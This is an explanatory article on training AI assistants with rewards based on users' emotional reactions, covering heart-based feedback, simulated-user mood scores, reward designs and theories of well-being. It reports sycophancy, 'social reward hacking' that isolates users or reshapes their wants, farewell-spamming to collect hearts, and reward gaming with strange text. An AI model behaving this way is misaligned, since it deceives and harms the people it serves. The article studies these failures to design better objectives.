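# Training AI to improve how people feel without manipulating them: objectives and constraints

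## What does it mean to train an AI on how people feel?

Developers train AI assistants partly on people's reactions. They collect signs of how people reacted to the assistant's replies, turn those signs into a number, and adjust the system to raise that number. A sign may be a thumbs-up, a heart, a smile on camera or an answer to a question about mood. When developers use the sign as a measure of emotion, they are training the system on how people feel. An emotional reaction here means what a person feels or shows in response to a reply, at that moment. Well-being is how well the person's life goes for them, which may differ a good deal from how they feel now.

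A system can get good reactions by helping people, but also by flattering them, making them dependent, or changing what they want. The difficulty is finding an objective and constraints that reward good emotional outcomes without rewarding the system for merely triggering feelings.

Many people already talk to chatbots about their private troubles. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support. Among adults under 30, one in five used them for this, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts put the figure at 31% of regular British users. Their figure is higher partly because it excludes people who seldom or never use these models and counts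 requests for help with decisions.

Suppose Maya has quarrelled with her sister and is partly at fault. That evening she asks an assistant whether she was wrong. Suppose also that we could measure her mood from 0 to 100 after each of three possible replies, once that evening and once a month later.

| Reply to Maya (invented figures) | Mood that evening | Mood a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Candid and kind: she was partly at fault | 50 | 75 |
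| Endorsing: she did nothing wrong | 85 | 45 |
| Isolating: only the assistant understands her | 80 | 35 |

After the candid reply, she feels flat that evening, then calls her sister and makes up with her. After the endorsing reply, she goes to bed content, but the quarrel becomes more entrenched. After the isolating reply, she stops talking to other people about the quarrel.

### How a system learns from a score

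The assistant is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write replies. Its policy is its learned way of choosing what to say, which makes some replies to Maya's message more likely than others. Reinforcement learning trains the system to make a number, called the reward, as large as possible. The system produces replies, each reply receives a reward, and the procedure shifts the policy so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

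This procedure reinforces replies that score well, regardless of why they do. If the reward is Maya's mood that evening, and the assistant tries all three replies on many people in her position, training will favour the endorsing reply even if nobody intends flattery, because it scores 85 and the others score 80 and 50.

Training needs far more scores than people can provide, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score a person would give. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard method, which has the same name as the book. Developers first teach a language model to answer questions instead of merely continuing a text. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train the reward model on them, so that it can score any new answer with a single number. Finally, the language model writes many answers,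 the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model based on those scores.

One benefit of learning from human feedback is warmth. Lambert contrasts two answers to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt one tells the person to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one calls the stress a normal reaction and suggests one quick run-through, then rest. Lambert credits the method with producing answers of the warmer kind.

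How far ahead the consequences of a reply count towards the reward is the horizon. In the usual recipe it is very short: the reward model marks one reply, and nothing that happens afterwards enters the mark. Reinforcement learning in general allows for more. The standard quantity, as Lambert gives it, is the expected value of a sum:

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + … + *γᵀrᵀ*

Here *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward one step later, and so on up to the horizon *T*. The discount factor *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

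If Maya's evening is step 0 and the end of the month is step 1, the candid reply scores 50 + 75*γ* and the endorsing reply scores 85 + 45*γ*. When only the evening counts (*γ* = 0), the endorsing reply scores 35 points higher. When the later mood counts in full (*γ* = 1), it still scores higher, by 130 to 125. The candid reply scores higher only if the later mood is weighted over a sixth more than the evening's, which is impossible with a discount factor because it cannot exceed 1. A longer horizon is therefore not enough by itself. The designer also has to decide how much the evening should count, if at all.

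Maya's mood is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the designer wants. Lambert's account of human feedback starts from the fact that nobody has a universally good reward for chatbots, so every score in use is a proxy. Lambert describes how continued training leads to over-optimisation, in which the real objective improves at first and then gets worse while the score keeps climbing. More data of the same sort does not fix this, because a million further reports of evening moods would only make the reward model better at predicting evening moods.

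How much this matters depends on the task. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that people's immediate preferences are a reasonable target when people can judge success at once, such as when they ask for a summary or a piece of code. Personal advice is harder to judge immediately. Maya can tell straight away whether a reply is pleasant, but whether it was good advice depends on what happens between her and her sister in the weeks after she rates it.

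### From a reply to a reward

Between the assistant's words and the number that training uses lie several steps:

reply → felt emotion → visible reaction → measurement → reward

Meta has published an example that shows all the later steps. Users of its chatbot can attach a heart to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) gathered a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict how likely a reply was to receive one. They then trained an assistant on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The assistant wrote four replies to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one that scored best.

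Maya really does feel better, as her 85 indicates, but a score can reflect a real feeling and still be misleading about the reply that produced it. Anderson and colleagues describe a person who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals and is told each time that the other person is probably just busy. Each answer may be reasonable, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation. A reward that scores one reply at a time doesn't measure that delay.

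People also express their feelings unevenly. Only about one message in a thousand on Meta's chatbot received a heart, and users tended to give hearts to close a conversation. Messages containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. An assistant can thus collect more hearts by saying goodbye more often, without making anyone happier. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people whose first day included more of them were more likely to be active in the second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of replies with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of being active. They treat this as a link to long-term satisfaction, but staying active is a doubtful sign of satisfaction because people who have come to depend on an assistant also come back. Of the three Mayas, the one who is told that only the assistant understands her has the most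 reason to return.

To record the reaction, researchers can ask people how they feel or use software to infer it from what they write. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written with the MIT Media Lab, warns that people's own reports may not capture their true feelings and that automatic classifiers may miss nuances. A classifier that mistook exclamation marks for joy, for example, would reward a more excitable style of conversation. The same work, which included an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, found that emotional engagement was rare and concentrated in a small group of users. The average across all users can therefore rise while the few who rely on the assistant most do worse.

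The last step is to turn the measurement into a reward. Usually no user sees the replies during training, so a reward model estimates what a user would have done. Meta's reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals low scores because people seldom react to a refusal with a heart. Some developers remove people at an earlier step and use emotion scores from a simulated user, a language model that plays a person and reports how that person feels.

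Han and colleagues tested the result on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version of the assistant. The versions differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts had in training.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

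A 28% gain means about 1.28 hearts per thousand messages instead of 1. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The version with the most weight on hearts also kept repeating its farewells to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues preferred the middle setting and said that they were not optimising satisfaction itself. The test could not establish how many of the extra hearts came from people the assistant had helped, because nobody checked how the users fared afterwards.

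### Four ways to raise the score

A system that scores higher than before may have helped with the person's problem, pleased the person, changed the person to be easier to please, corrupted the measurement, or done several of these at once.

The score was supposed to track how much the AI helps, and often it does. The panicking speaker who gets a usable plan feels better because the plan is good. In Maya's case, the helpful reply gets the lowest score of the evening because it tells her something she doesn't want to hear.

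Pleasing the person means telling them what they would like to hear, whether or not it is warranted. Such agreement or praise is called sycophancy. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that an automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of real conversations in which people sought guidance about their own lives, and in 25% of those about relationships. One common form was agreeing that the other party was in the wrong based only on the user's account, and the endorsing reply to Maya does nearly the same. Anderson and colleagues call sycophancy a predictable result of training on approval, and cite OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates, the best known of them from April 2025. Whether a reply is sycophantic depends on more than its wording. If the sister had been wholly to blame, "you did nothing wrong" would have been true, and perhaps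 what Maya needed, but the assistant hears only one side.

A system can also raise its score by changing the person. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that nudge users towards preferences that are easier to fulfil. It uses the term "social reward hacking" for when an AI uses social and relational cues to shape what people want and how they see things, in ways that increase its short-term reward but harm their long-term psychological well-being. Its examples include flattery and emotional tactics that keep a user from leaving. The paper compares this to a well-known thought experiment in which a cleaning robot, rewarded for how much mess it clears up, learns to knock over vases. The isolating reply works in much the same way. If Maya drifts from her sister and her friends, she needs more comfort and has fewer places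 to get it, so the assistant has more chances to earn its reward. She may also grow used to unconditional agreement and start to give candid replies lower ratings.

Corrupting the measurement means raising the score without changing how the person feels. Meta's farewells come close to this, since they relied on users' habit of tapping hearts at the end of a chat. Lambert mentions a purer case, in which a model repeats rare fragments of text because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. An assistant that begged Maya for a top rating before she closed the window would be doing something similar through social pressure.

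A reward based on one number from one moment cannot single out help, because a score of 85 counts the same however the system obtained it. The obvious fixes each solve only part of the problem. A more accurate reading of emotion would stop the assistant from gaining reward through farewells and quirks, but the endorsing reply would still score well because it did make Maya feel wonderful. A second reading after a month would count against that reply, provided the later score carried enough weight. It would also count against the isolating reply, but only because the invented Maya is miserable by then, at 35. If she had settled into the assistant's company, lost interest in her sister and reported a steady 80, the later reading would have favoured the isolating reply.

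## How are emotional reactions turned into a reward?

Simulated users can supply a mood score for every practice conversation. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Tencent in which one language model plays a person with a problem and scores that person's mood after each reply. A second model writes the replies and learns to raise the score. The name is short for "reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards".

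### A simulated friend with a mood score

The simulator comes from *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025), which used it to test models' social skills. Each simulated user has a persona, a background, a hidden intention and the goal of having a heart-to-heart talk. A language model writes the persona from three sentences of everyday chat and some character traits, adding a name, an age, a job, hobbies and a way of speaking. It then writes the background, which covers what happened, who is in conflict and what the character has already tried.

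The hidden intention is what the character really wants from the conversation. The simulator may hint at it but must not reveal it. RLVER uses eight such intentions. For example, one character wants practical advice, another wants a critical analysis of what went wrong, and another wants to hear that they were not at fault. The background also describes which kinds of reply will raise or lower the character's mood, which determines much of the scoring before the conversation starts.

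Each turn then goes as follows:

1. The model in training writes a reply.
2. The simulator works out what the reply is trying to express and whether it fits the hidden intention.
3. It writes down the character's thoughts and feelings about the reply.
4. It moves the mood score, which runs from 0 to 100, up or down by at most 10 points.
5. It writes the character's next message in a tone that matches the new score.

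The conversation ends when the score reaches 100, when it falls very low, or when the turns run out. The reward for the whole conversation is the final score divided by 100:

*r* = *e_T* / 100

Suppose the simulator plays Maya, who has quarrelled with her sister and is partly at fault. If her hidden intention is to hear that she did nothing wrong, replies that endorse her view might raise her emotion score to 90 and earn a reward of 0.9. Another of the eight hidden intentions is to reflect on her own part in the quarrel, and with that one the candid reply would earn more. The hidden intention in her script therefore determines which behaviour is rewarded, even when the person and the quarrel are the same.

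The score is also narrower than the word "emotion" suggests, because the simulator's instructions define it as whether the character "enjoys and is engaged in the current dialogue". Maya could enjoy the conversation and be no closer to making up with her sister. The model in training is similarly told that it is chatting with a friend and that its goal is "to improve your friend's mood or to make your relationship with them closer". The isolating reply, which tells Maya that only the assistant understands her, could achieve both.

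Wang and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios for training and 100 for testing, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They compared two training algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) limits how much a single update can change the model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) runs several conversations from the same starting point (four here) and rewards each relative to the group's average. They tried each algorithm with and without requiring the model to write out its reasoning before replying.

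Before training, the model scored 13.3 out of 100 on the benchmark. Training with PPO raised the score to 61.7 without written reasoning and 79.2 with it. GRPO raised it to 68.3 and 72.0, respectively. In the best run, the share of conversations that ended with a perfect mood score rose from 2% to 42%, and the share that ended below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model that led the benchmark at the time, scored 82.4. Training did little harm to the small model's other abilities, and its score on a mathematics test fell only from 77.8 to 76.6.

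The model's style also changed, with praise and deeper empathy becoming much more common. Advice stayed rare, but in the best run it began to raise the simulated user's mood instead of lowering it. On a scale from −5 (focused on solutions) to +5 (focused on empathy), the model moved from −4.5 to above +4. Wang and colleagues describe this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, though it may only be a move towards what the simulated users scored highly.

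### Changing what the number counts

A final mood score depends partly on who the user is, since some people would end the conversation cheerful whatever the assistant said. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, remove this effect by comparing replies with one another. Their system helps people complete tasks by looking up options in a database. At each turn it drafts several replies to the same message, and a simulated user reacts to each draft with an emotion that counts as +1 (positive), 0 (neutral) or −1 (negative). The reward, which they call the emotion advantage, is

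(*m* − mean of *m*) / (standard deviation of *m*)

where *m* is the value of the reaction to one draft, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the drafts. If every draft gets the same reaction, the system learns nothing about emotion from that turn.

This isolates the effect of the reply, but it still rewards flattery. Suppose the endorsing and isolating replies both leave Maya pleased (+1) and the candid one leaves her feeling neutral (0). The first two receive about +0.71 each and the candid one −1.41. Training would push the assistant away from candour even though candour did not upset her. Feng and colleagues add a second reward for completing the user's task, which rewards the system for being useful as well as pleasant. In their experiments, adding emotional signals generally improved both task success and users' sentiment. But Maya's quarrel involves no such task whose completion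 a program could check.

A single score also hides the difference between calming a person and winning their trust. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, therefore keep two, one for the simulated user's distress and one for the relationship, meaning how willing the user is to engage with or trust the model. Every scenario specifies a starting value, a successful value and a failed value for each. A final value counts as its progress from the start towards success, from 0 to +1, or towards failure, from 0 to −1:

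*f* = (final − start) / (success − start), if it moved towards success

*f* = −(final − start) / (failure − start), if it moved towards failure

The reward is the average of two scores, one for distress and one for the relationship. If distress falls from 80 to 60 during a conversation, and 40 counts as success, it has moved halfway to success and scores +0.5. If the relationship also falls from 20 to 10, and 0 counts as failure, it has moved halfway to failure and scores −0.5. The average is then 0, so the assistant gets no reward for soothing the person while losing their trust.

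Capping the reward at +1 can remove the bonus for flattery, although it doesn't reward candor over flattery. Zhu and colleagues set successful values at what a good conversation could realistically achieve. In scenes where the user presses the model to abandon a necessary boundary, success does not require the user to be happy with the refusal. If success for Maya's mood that evening is set at 50, the candid reply reaches 50 and earns the full reward, and the endorsing reply, at 85, earns no more. The relationship score has its own weakness, because the isolating reply might well raise it.

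All fifteen models that Zhu and colleagues tested scored below zero in scenes that required holding a boundary, so on average the simulated users ended worse off than they began. Training on the new reward raised one small model's overall score from −22.4 to +22.4, but its score in the boundary scenes reached only +0.2.

People also differ in what comforts them. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion chatbot using a judge that infers from the conversation what sort of person the user is and what they need at that moment. The researchers distrust asking users directly, because someone who says they like enthusiastic replies may want calm, practical help when stressed. The judge compares the model's reply with a reference reply of middling quality and gives a reward of 1 if the model's reply suits the user better and 0 if not. A second reward encourages the model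 to sound human. The judge can adapt to each user, but if it correctly inferred that Maya likes reassurance, it would favour the endorsing reply.

Needs can also change within a conversation. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called CARE, which writes new marking criteria at every turn. It divides empathy into understanding the person's situation, acknowledging their feelings and strengthening their ability to act. Each part *d* gets a weight *w_d*, and the weights add up to 1. The reward is

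*r* = Σ *w_d* × (average score on the criteria for *d*)

In one example, where a user faced a possible break-up, the weights were 0.40 for understanding, 0.35 for feelings and 0.25 for action. On average, feelings had the largest weight early in the conversation, and understanding overtook it around the eighth turn. For Maya, this could mean comfort first and a candid discussion of the quarrel later.

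CARE also changes what the reward measures, from the simulated user's mood to a judge's opinion of the reply. Huang and colleagues trained the model that writes the judging criteria partly on 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared. On 166 new pairs, scores based on its criteria were higher for the reply people preferred in 59% of cases, higher for the other reply in 29%, and tied in the rest. The researchers warn that an adaptive reward can make a system more persuasive as well as more supportive, and call for monitoring for manipulation and over-reliance.

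Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, combine the reply's qualities with the user's likely reaction. One judge scores how well the model has understood the user, based on an analysis that the model writes before replying. Another scores how well the reply expresses that understanding, and a third estimates how the user would receive it. The reward uses the harmonic mean of the three scores:

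*r*_emp = 3 / (1/*r*_res + 1/*r*_exp + 1/*r*_rec)

A single low score pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.67 but a harmonic mean of 0.42, so a reply that Maya would love still gets a low reward if the model has misread her. A fourth judge, the "bystander", can only lower the reward, by up to 0.5, for replies that are long-winded, repetitive, inaccurate or overly flattering.

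When the researchers removed the bystander, the model's warmth score on a separate test of emotional intelligence rose from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20, while its overall score fell from 66.6 to 64.9 out of 100. The penalty had evidently reduced some warmth that did not help. But the penalty treats flattery as a fault of style, so a short, plain "you did nothing wrong" could pass even if it were false, because the bystander has heard only Maya's side.

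### Faces, voices, words and ratings

Simulated users report their moods on demand, but with real people a system has to infer the mood from something they do, such as tapping a heart icon.

*Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (Keerthana and Gupta, 2025) proposes a health-support system that would estimate a user's emotional state from the sentiment of their text, their tone of voice and their own reports. Its reward would add a score for engagement and a score for how well the system's action suits that state, then subtract a penalty for unsafe actions. The proposal has not yet been tested in an experiment.

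Behaviour is easier to collect. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (Jain, Pitsko and colleagues, 2025) infers emotions from how 1,000 simulated users scroll and watch videos. It uses rules of thumb to label a day of steady viewing and frequent interaction "happy", and a day of much scrolling and little watching "stressed". If heavy use counts as happiness, rewarding happiness means rewarding heavy use.

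Ratings come directly from people, but they usually concern a reply's wording. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial Emotion* that training on ratings gives a model no information about whether its comforting words helped anyone. The model learns which phrases score well with annotators, who may never have had the user's problem.

A camera can record a person's expression, but psychologists disagree about how much a face reveals about what someone feels. From the late 1960s, Paul Ekman and others showed photographs of posed expressions to people in many countries, including communities in New Guinea with little outside contact. Most people matched the faces to the same few emotions. Ekman concluded that anger, fear, happiness and a few other emotions each have an expression shared across cultures.

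In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found the link between facial expressions and emotions too weak to support confident readings of individual faces. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they also show anger in many other ways and often scowl when they aren't angry. By contrast, Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues reported in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021) that particular expressions tend to occur in the same kinds of situation across the world. They had used a neural network to study six million videos from 144 countries.

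The two findings are compatible because a pattern that holds across millions of videos can still mislead about one person at one moment, and a reward is based on that person's reaction at that moment. Expressions can also match the occasion rather than the feeling, as when people smile at a wedding they would rather not attend. Training could further weaken the link between smiles and feelings, because a system rewarded for smiles will learn to do whatever produces them, including making remarks that people smile at out of politeness.

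### Does an explained score resist gaming?

Wang, Ma and colleagues argue that RLVER's simulator is hard to game. They say it is deterministic, follows set reasoning steps to derive each change in mood from the persona, the goal and the conversation, and records the reasons for each change. An ordinary reward model outputs scores without reasons. They also varied the simulated users so that no single taste would dominate, and checked whether the model had simply learned to write longer replies. In the best run, replies grew longer only after the mood scores had risen.

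The check on length rules out one trick. The argument from determinism is weaker, because the simulator is a language model and its score depends on its learned judgement. Repeatable scores can still be wrong, and repeatability can make the errors easier to exploit, because a trick that works once will work every time. The written reasons let a researcher see why the simulated Maya gained eight points, but the same model wrote both the reasons and the score. Zhang and colleagues criticise the simulator for both playing the user and scoring the conversation. In their own test environment, the model that plays the user does not know the scoring criteria.

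Their chatbot also gamed the reward when they used a leading language model to judge whether replies sounded human. The reward kept rising while the chatbot produced strange text that fooled the judge.

A better test is to change the judge. Wang, Ma and colleagues used a stricter simulator, which reveals less and approves a reply only if it meets the simulator's specific goal. Their best model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6. A model trained on the stricter simulator did worse, scoring 44.7 on the same strict test. Huang and colleagues ran RLVER's benchmark with three other models as judges. They also ran EMPA, a different test that measures how far and how steadily a conversation improves a simulated person's state.

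| Test and judge | Before training | After RLVER |
|---|---|---|
| RLVER's benchmark, original simulator | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| RLVER's benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 46.5 |
| RLVER's benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 53.1 |
| RLVER's benchmark, GPT-5.5 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| EMPA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.4 | 26.1 |
| EMPA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 14.7 |
| EMPA, GPT-5.5 | 23.0 | 19.2 |

The gains on RLVER's own benchmark shrink under a different judge but don't disappear, so the model learned more than the quirks of one simulator. On EMPA, it improved under only one of the three judges. Huang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but PERM also found little transfer. On PERM's separate test of emotional intelligence, RLVER's model scored 60.1 before training and 61.8 after.

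PERM shows the opposite pattern. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, it raised scores on the emotional-intelligence test under all three judges but brought no clear gain on RLVER's benchmark. Each of these two methods did best on the kind of test that resembled its own reward.

Judge models can also be biased towards themselves. Zhu and colleagues ranked fifteen models using two of them, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as simulators. Qwen3-Max came third in its own ranking and eleventh in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro came second in its own and tenth in Qwen3-Max's. Without those self-ratings, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical order. Agreement with people who tried the models was lower, at 0.82 for Qwen3-Max and 0.70 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

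CARE has the broadest support. Replacing RLVER's mood score with CARE raised results on all three tests under all three judges. Fifteen annotators with backgrounds related to psychology also chose CARE's replies 51.5% of the time, against 24.6% for RLVER's and 23.9% for a third method's. But the annotators were choosing the best reply to someone else's problem. If Maya's script says that she wants to hear she is blameless, a simulator can give a reply that says so high marks every time, with sensible reasons, and other judges may agree. Those marks would correctly reflect what pleases her, but they wouldn't measure whether she and her sister were speaking a month later.

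## What counts as a good emotional outcome?

A perfect record of what pleases Maya would not settle whether pleasing her is the right goal. Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this question long before chatbots made it practical. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to reward very intelligent machines for human happiness. Yudkowsky, who studied the dangers of such machines at the Singularity Institute, thought the results would be fatal.

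In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed using human happiness to reward AI, in two stages. Simple programs would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build that skill permanently into more powerful machines, whose reward would be positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. Hibbard preferred this to a code of laws because a very clever machine might search any code for loopholes.

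Hibbard's proposal already rewarded machines for more than smiles. They would also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and treat those predictions as rewards. He warned against rewarding average happiness alone, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

Yudkowsky raised two objections to rewarding a machine for human happiness, and Hibbard quoted and answered them in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), a message to a mailing list. The machine could earn its reward by giving people "euphoride", an imaginary drug that makes them euphoric, or by manufacturing vast numbers of tiny mannequins, which it would count as happy people although nobody is happy. The drug does make real people happy, so a remedy for one problem may do nothing about the other.

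### Counterfeit smiles

Hibbard's main answer to the counterfeits was better recognition. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of assuming that a machine could be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

In *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) replied that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as the designer wants. His essay *Magical Categories* illustrates this with a possibly apocryphal story. Researchers trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks, and it did well on photographs they had held back but failed in the army's own tests. The photographs of tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and those of empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

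Suppose the training pictures for Hibbard's machine show smiling people, marked positive, and frowns, cats and boats, marked negative. The rule "a smiling human being" fits every picture, but so does "anything with the shape of a smile". Years later, the machine is able to build a smiley face out of molecules. It can recognize that the face is not a person, but the training pictures don't determine whether the face counts as positive, and more intelligence would not supply that missing information.

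Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this exchange. The companion chatbot learned to write strange text because a judge model scored it as human, which is a small modern case of counterfeiting. Hibbard's optimism about recognition has still held up fairly well, since a language model trained on human writing can easily explain why a molecular smiley is not a happy person. But a judge that is right about ordinary cases can still be wrong about the unusual ones that training produces.

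In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) also pointed to a revised design from 2004 with two sets of learning processes. One would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, guided by people's agreement, and the other would learn how to act. Two days later, Hibbard explicitly rejected the idea of fixing recognition in advance. Continued learning helps when bodies, faces and customs change, and lets people correct mistakes they notice. Yudkowsky answered that the machine could fake people's agreement too, with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

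Even a flawless smile detector would not measure happiness. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky imagines a powerful machine that wires human faces into permanent smiles. Those smiles would be on real faces but would not indicate that anyone was happy, so the machine would need to detect happiness itself.

### A drug that works

Hibbard argued against the drug by appealing to the long term. In the 2003 message, he expected an intelligent machine to learn that people are happy with a loving family, enough food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappy when they are lonely or addicted. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) made "long-term life satisfaction" the target and weighted later rewards heavily, so that the machine would not pander to immediate pleasure.

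This deals with ordinary drugs, whose users later suffer from tolerance, illness and addiction, but not with a drug that keeps working. Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, raised that case in June 2006, describing a machine that finds people's pleasure centres and leaves them switched on. Hibbard replied that most people would not recognise this as life satisfaction, because they look for someone who is active, loved and busy with meaningful work. But Powell had already suggested that the machine could switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead.

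Hibbard's reply works only by changing the machine's reward so that it depends on what people do and have as well as on how they feel. If the machine must give people love, work and an active life, it gets little reward for keeping them in bed in constant bliss.

Stimulating pleasure directly has some precedent. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites experiments from the 1950s in which researchers put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains, and reports similar effects in psychiatric patients with electrodes.

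If a sensor measured everyone's happiness without error, mannequins would score nothing and a miserable person with a fixed smile would score badly. But the drugged people would correctly score 100. Better measurement therefore would not resolve the objection about the drug, because the fault lies in what the designer chose to measure.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) conceded that the 2001 proposal might lead a machine to alter people so that they expressed more happiness. One illustration in the book shows a machine helping a man and then operating on his brain, after which it receives its reward whether it helps or not. Hibbard now proposed scoring possible futures by people's present values, which raises the question of whose preferences should count when they change.

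### Six possible targets

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains, and they usually sort theories of it into three families. Hedonism identifies well-being with pleasure and the absence of pain, desire theories with getting what one wants, and objective list theories with goods such as friendship and knowledge. Each theory allows different objectives, so a designer has more than three options for what to measure.

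| Target | Objective it implies | Reply to Maya it favours | Case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary feeling | Raise her mood just after the reply | Endorsing | Flattery that makes her miserable later |
| Feeling summed over time | Raise her total mood over all the days that follow | Candid, unless she grows content with only the assistant | A lifelong drug with no side effects |
| Life satisfaction | Raise her own verdict on her life | Candid, if her sister matters to that verdict | Someone who has learned to expect very little |
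| Satisfied desires | Make what she wants come true | Depends on which desire counts | An addict with an endless supply |
| Flourishing | Improve several goods without sacrificing any one of them | Candid | Someone who is better off leaving a cruel family |
| Fitting emotions | Shrink the gap between what she feels and what the situation warrants | Candid | A bereaved person whose grief never eases |

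### Feeling now and feeling in total

Hedonism need not mean chasing the pleasure of the moment. Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century philosopher, measured a pleasure by its intensity and its duration, so an hour of mild contentment can outweigh a minute of delight. As a reward, this is the sum

*H* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h_n*

where *h* is the person's mood on each day and *n* is the number of days. Suppose Maya's mood on the evening of the reply lasts one day, and her later mood holds for the other 29 days of the month. The candid reply then earns 50 + 29 × 75 = 2,225 points, the endorsing reply 1,390 and the isolating reply 1,095. Counting every day puts the candid reply ahead because her later mood lasts much longer.

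The sum still leaves out how she comes by her mood. A steady 80 would total 2,400 points, more than the candid reply brings, even if the assistant were her only company. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a soul waiting to be born may choose eighty years of fulfilling human life or the life of an oyster, which feels only faint pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. If the human life is worth 100 points a day and the oyster's 1, the oyster's total is higher after 8,000 years. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived, though some accept the sum's result.

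The best-known argument against judging a life by feelings alone comes from *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974). Nozick imagines neuropsychologists who could make you think and feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. He asks whether you would plug in for life.

Most people recoil from the idea of plugging into a machine that would give them a simulated life of pleasure. They might do so because other people need them, so Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) rules out that reason by asking the reader to imagine being the last person alive. A hedonist must still say that plugging in would make that person's life go better.

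Nozick then imagined more machines, according to Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement* on the essay. One turns you into whatever sort of person you want to be, and another also produces the right effects in the world. Nozick thought people would refuse these too, because they want to live their own lives in contact with reality.

People may refuse to enter the experience machine partly because they are attached to the life they already have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* lists this "status quo bias" among the main issues. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard tested it by asking students to imagine learning that their present life was a simulation and that they could leave it. When he told them nothing about their life outside, close to half chose to stay, although nearly everyone should have left if contact with reality were all that mattered.

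Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven later found that people were more willing to take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than to enter the experience machine. A chatbot is closer to the pill, since its user carries on living among other people. These results weaken the claim that nobody would trade truth for comfort, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that many people care about more than how they feel. A reward based only on feeling leaves out whatever else they care about.

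People also adapt to what happens to them. In *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 winners of large lottery prizes and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were not reliably happier than a comparison group, and they took less pleasure in everyday things such as talking with a friend. The paralysed group was less happy than the others, but its average was still above the midpoint of the happiness scale. The samples were small, and in later studies that followed people over many years, happiness often did not fully recover after severe disability or unemployment.

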